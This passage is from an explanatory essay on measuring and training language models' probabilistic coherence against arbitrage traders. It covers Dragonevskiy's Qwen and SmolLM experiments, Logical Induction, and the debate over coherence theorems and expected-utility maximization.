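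This seems correct for the trader, who would use both formats whatever he thought about the port. The two sides are discussing different questions. The imitator's 0.7 is a good answer to "How likely is a text in this style to affirm the claim?" but a poor answer to "How likely is the claim to be true?" If people who write formally were better informed, the first answer would be evidence about the second, but then the model should use what they know however the question is phrased.

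The answer is weaker for ordinary users, whose choice of words may be related to their circumstances. Dragonevskiy requires agreement only between formats that the deployer has declared equivalent. That declaration may be wrong, so the auditor should check the records.

The theorem also describes a perfect imitator, whereas companies train most deployed models further to answer questions and follow instructions. That training could narrow or widen the price gap. The theorem shows that imitation alone can produce a gap, but we need measurements to tell how large it is in deployed models.

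### Training a model against a trader

Dragonevskiy measured four small models that already had such further training: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. Dragonevskiy took each model's credences from the probabilities it gave to the possible first words of its answer. Within a single format, the median arbitrage profit was at most 0.024 for every model, below the preprint's planned threshold of 0.05 for abandoning the project.

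The larger gaps were between formats, in an analysis that was not part of that plan. The average profit between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English was 0.15 against the smallest Qwen model, 0.02 against the middle one and 0.06 against the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and people's ages, but on mountain heights and river lengths, the median profit against it on negations and rewordings was 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.

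Some apparent incoherence came from the measuring software. In the first run, a Cyrillic letter that labelled one option was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true", so the program recorded some answers backwards. An auditor who found a gap of 0.4 would want to rule out this kind of error before attributing the gap to the model.

The training experiments began with the smallest Qwen model. A control version learned only to answer factual questions correctly. Another version had the same training plus a penalty equal to the most a trader could earn by betting on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. On claims that neither version had seen in training, the trader's median profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.331 against the control and 0.003 against the penalized version.

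But two of the four penalized runs ended up doing no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning, such as working out that one thing is larger than another from two other comparisons. Further tests showed that a model could leave a trader no sure profit, and so avoid the penalty, without being informative. It could give every claim a probability of 0.5, or give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

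A second experiment added a calibration term, which penalized the squared error of the model's probabilities on claims whose truth was known. These are the averages over ten runs of each version:

| | Control | Trader penalty and calibration term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median profit from negations | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.832 | 0.848 |

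Eight of the ten runs with both the calibration term and the trader penalty met the preprint's standard for stability. The calibration term may not fully explain this result, because the experiment also kept the best intermediate version of each model. In a later test, the calibration term without the trader penalty reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not narrow the gap between formats, so the penalty seems to have narrowed that gap in the earlier runs.

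Results were less reliable for the 7-billion-parameter model. The profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but in one run in four, accuracy on facts dropped to near chance. Gentler settings avoided this in four further runs, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

Even before any of the new training, this model's low profits within a format coincided with near-maximal confidence on most questions. At the tenth percentile, its confidence was still equivalent to a probability of about 0.95 for one answer or the other. Part of its apparent coherence therefore came from giving nearly everything a probability close to 0 or 1. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly and was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones.

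These experiments support using exploitability as one part of a training target, alongside a score for accuracy. On its own, exploitability rewards consistency, and a model's answers can be consistent without being informative. Andrews likewise proposes adding penalties for incoherence to other training signals rather than training on them alone. Anyone who reports a fall in arbitrage profit should also report the model's accuracy and its confidence on questions that nobody could answer.

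Forcing two answers to agree can also make the better one worse, just as the weather agent's correction worsened her forecast of rain. When Dragonevskiy adjusted an untrained model's answers to make them coherent, accuracy on pairs of reworded claims fell from 50 to 47 per cent.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, also worry that a penalty of this kind could disrupt training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that common measures of consistency are unreliable. They study preferences, specifically whether a consumer's purchases are consistent with stable tastes. Instead of using a penalty, they trained a forecasting model on synthetic purchases by perfectly consistent consumers. This reduced its errors in predicting real people's choices by 17 to 31 per cent, although only 20 of the 154 people were fully consistent. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods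 on a language model's probabilities.

### Why full coherence is too much to ask

The trader in these experiments could use only two bets at a time. Other books need more. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each wear either a red hat or a blue one, and an agent is certain of three claims:

- Ann's hat and Ben's are different colours.
- Ben's hat and Cleo's are different colours.
- Ann's hat and Cleo's are different colours.

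Any two of the three claims can be true together, so a test that checks only two at a time finds nothing wrong. But with only two colours, the three can't all be true. An agent who pays 1 for a bet on each claim spends 3 and gets back at most 2.

A tester could check every set of three claims, then every set of four, and so on. For any fixed set size this is manageable, because each set is a small problem and the number of sets grows only as a power of the number of claims. Checking all the claims together is much harder, because 300 independent yes-or-no facts produce 2³⁰⁰ possible cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the linear program needs a condition for each.

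Cleverer methods can avoid listing every case in some problems, but probably not in all, because checking coherence is NP-complete in general. Roughly, this means that every coherent set of credences has a short proof of its coherence that a computer can check quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a proof quickly. Most computer scientists think there isn't one. The difficulty arises even for an agent who is certain of every claim on a list. The agent is coherent only if all the claims can be true together, and deciding whether a list of logical statements can all be true is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

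Dragonevskiy goes too far in concluding that any system with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level, such as sets of three claims. A system could assume that Ann's hat is red and the others are blue, and answer every question about the hats accordingly. Its answers would be perfectly coherent and need hardly any computing, but it would be certain of things it had no reason to believe. The hard part is being coherent while also respecting what one knows and staying uncertain about the rest. An auditor who demanded only coherence might get the kind of overconfidence that appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model.

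*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out a further problem with bets on mathematical claims. De Finetti's test lets a bookie exploit any logical fact that he knows and the reasoner doesn't, so only an ideal agent who knows every logical truth is safe.

### Traders with limited computing power

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper by the same group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, weakens the test by limiting the traders. Each day, a reasoner publishes a price for every sentence in a formal language, for a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow proof process adds to a list of established theorems.

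A trader is a procedure that places orders based on the day's prices. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day, we work out what its holdings would be worth in every case compatible with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these possible values rise without limit over time but never fall below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader exploits.

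Suppose that a sentence's price swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. A trader can repeatedly buy at 0.3 and sell at 0.7, making $0.40 each time. Its possible losses are limited but its gains are not, so by this criterion it exploits the reasoner. A logical inductor's prices must therefore converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues show by similar arguments that the final prices obey the laws of probability.

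"Logical Induction" also shows that a logical inductor learns patterns before it can prove the relevant facts. It learns to give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of about 0.1 if it has no efficient way to calculate that digit. If a program can output only one number, the inductor learns that the probabilities of "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" can't add up to more than 1, even if the program would take far too long to run.

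Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. In outline, their algorithm considers a larger set of possible traders each day, combines their orders into those of a single large trader, and looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor guarantees about how soon its prices become sensible.

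The criterion therefore can't serve as an audit. A logical inductor's price could swing between 0.3 and 0.7 a million times before settling, so no finite record of losses proves that a reasoner has failed to meet the criterion. A logical inductor also has only one price per sentence per day, so it can't represent a price difference between two formats. An auditor can still borrow the idea of specifying the trader. For the prediction market, that means deciding which order formats he can use, how many contracts he can buy and how much computation he can use, and then testing against a trader with those powers.

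### Whether capable systems will stop being exploitable

Some people expect exploitability to disappear without intervention, because a system that loses money needlessly will lose out to one that doesn't. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Garrabrant and colleagues worked, developed it. The usual conclusion, which goes beyond credences, is that advanced AI systems will behave as if they were maximizing expected utility, meaning that they always choose the option with the highest average value according to some consistent set of probabilities and values.

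Yudkowsky starts with simple examples of waste, such as an agent who pays a cent to have a switch thrown and another cent to have it thrown back. He thinks many theorems show that an agent who avoids such waste must be coherent, and he compares them to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". If he is right, making a system more competent should make it more coherent, whatever its designers intend.

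Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid guaranteed losses. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, makes no reference to losses and shows only that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain only credences, so an agent with coherent credences could still have preferences that no expected-utility maximizer would have.

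Thornley's main target is completeness, an axiom that requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you would still have no preference, you have a gap in your preferences, which violates completeness.

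A trader could exploit the gap only if you made two trades, and your preferences don't require you to make both. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. The trader offers you the album in exchange for both, and you might accept, since you don't prefer what you have. He then offers you the egg alone for the album. You might accept that too, which would leave you a dollar poorer. Thornley points out that you can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. If you know which trades are coming and can think ahead, this policy protects you without ever requiring you to act against your preferences.

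In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah objected to the claim that no coherence theorems exist. He proved one, which shows that if an agent has a definite price for every swap and no one can profit by leading it through a cycle of swaps, its preferences aren't circular. Shah noted that having a price for every swap already assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it isn't a coherence theorem in his sense, because it rules out only circular preferences and doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. By the end they agreed on most of the substance. Shah also thinks that coherence alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, and that this needs a separate argument that a system will have goals. A follow-up post, *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, tries to make the disputed claim precise and argues that it is false in general.

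The philosopher Adam Bales rejects more of the argument. According to a summary by Harris, he denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of a system that did maximize it. The second claim can fail when an agent violates continuity, another axiom about preferences. Such an agent might pay a fixed sum to avoid a terrible outcome, however unlikely. This may be foolish, but the agent isn't certain to end up worse off, because the payment might prevent that outcome.

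These objections mostly concern preferences. The mathematical case is stronger for credences, because the Dutch book theorem connects sure losses with violations of the probability axioms. But the theorem assumes that the agent has a single fair price for each claim and will trade at that price with anyone. A capable system could stop losing money by changing how it sets prices or trades, while keeping its inconsistent credences.

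The prediction market could do this in at least two ways. It could set separate buying and selling prices, as Hannah might at high stakes, buying the port contract only at 0.30 and selling it only at 0.70. Or it could keep a record of its trades and never buy back a contract for more than the sale price, which is close to Thornley's policy. Either way, the trader loses the guaranteed profit, but the model still gives 0.7 in one format and 0.3 in the other.

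Competitive pressure also comes only from losses that actually happen. Prices in a market that traders exploit every day will probably become consistent. The shipping company might never discover that its ships take different routes when a clerk changes the wording, because no trader is exploiting the inconsistency.

The evidence is mixed on whether more competent systems are more coherent. In the stock experiment, the more accurate models were usually more coherent. But in Dragonevskiy's first training experiment, learning to answer factual questions raised the control version's accuracy on new facts from 55 to 86 per cent, while its median profit from negations also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331.
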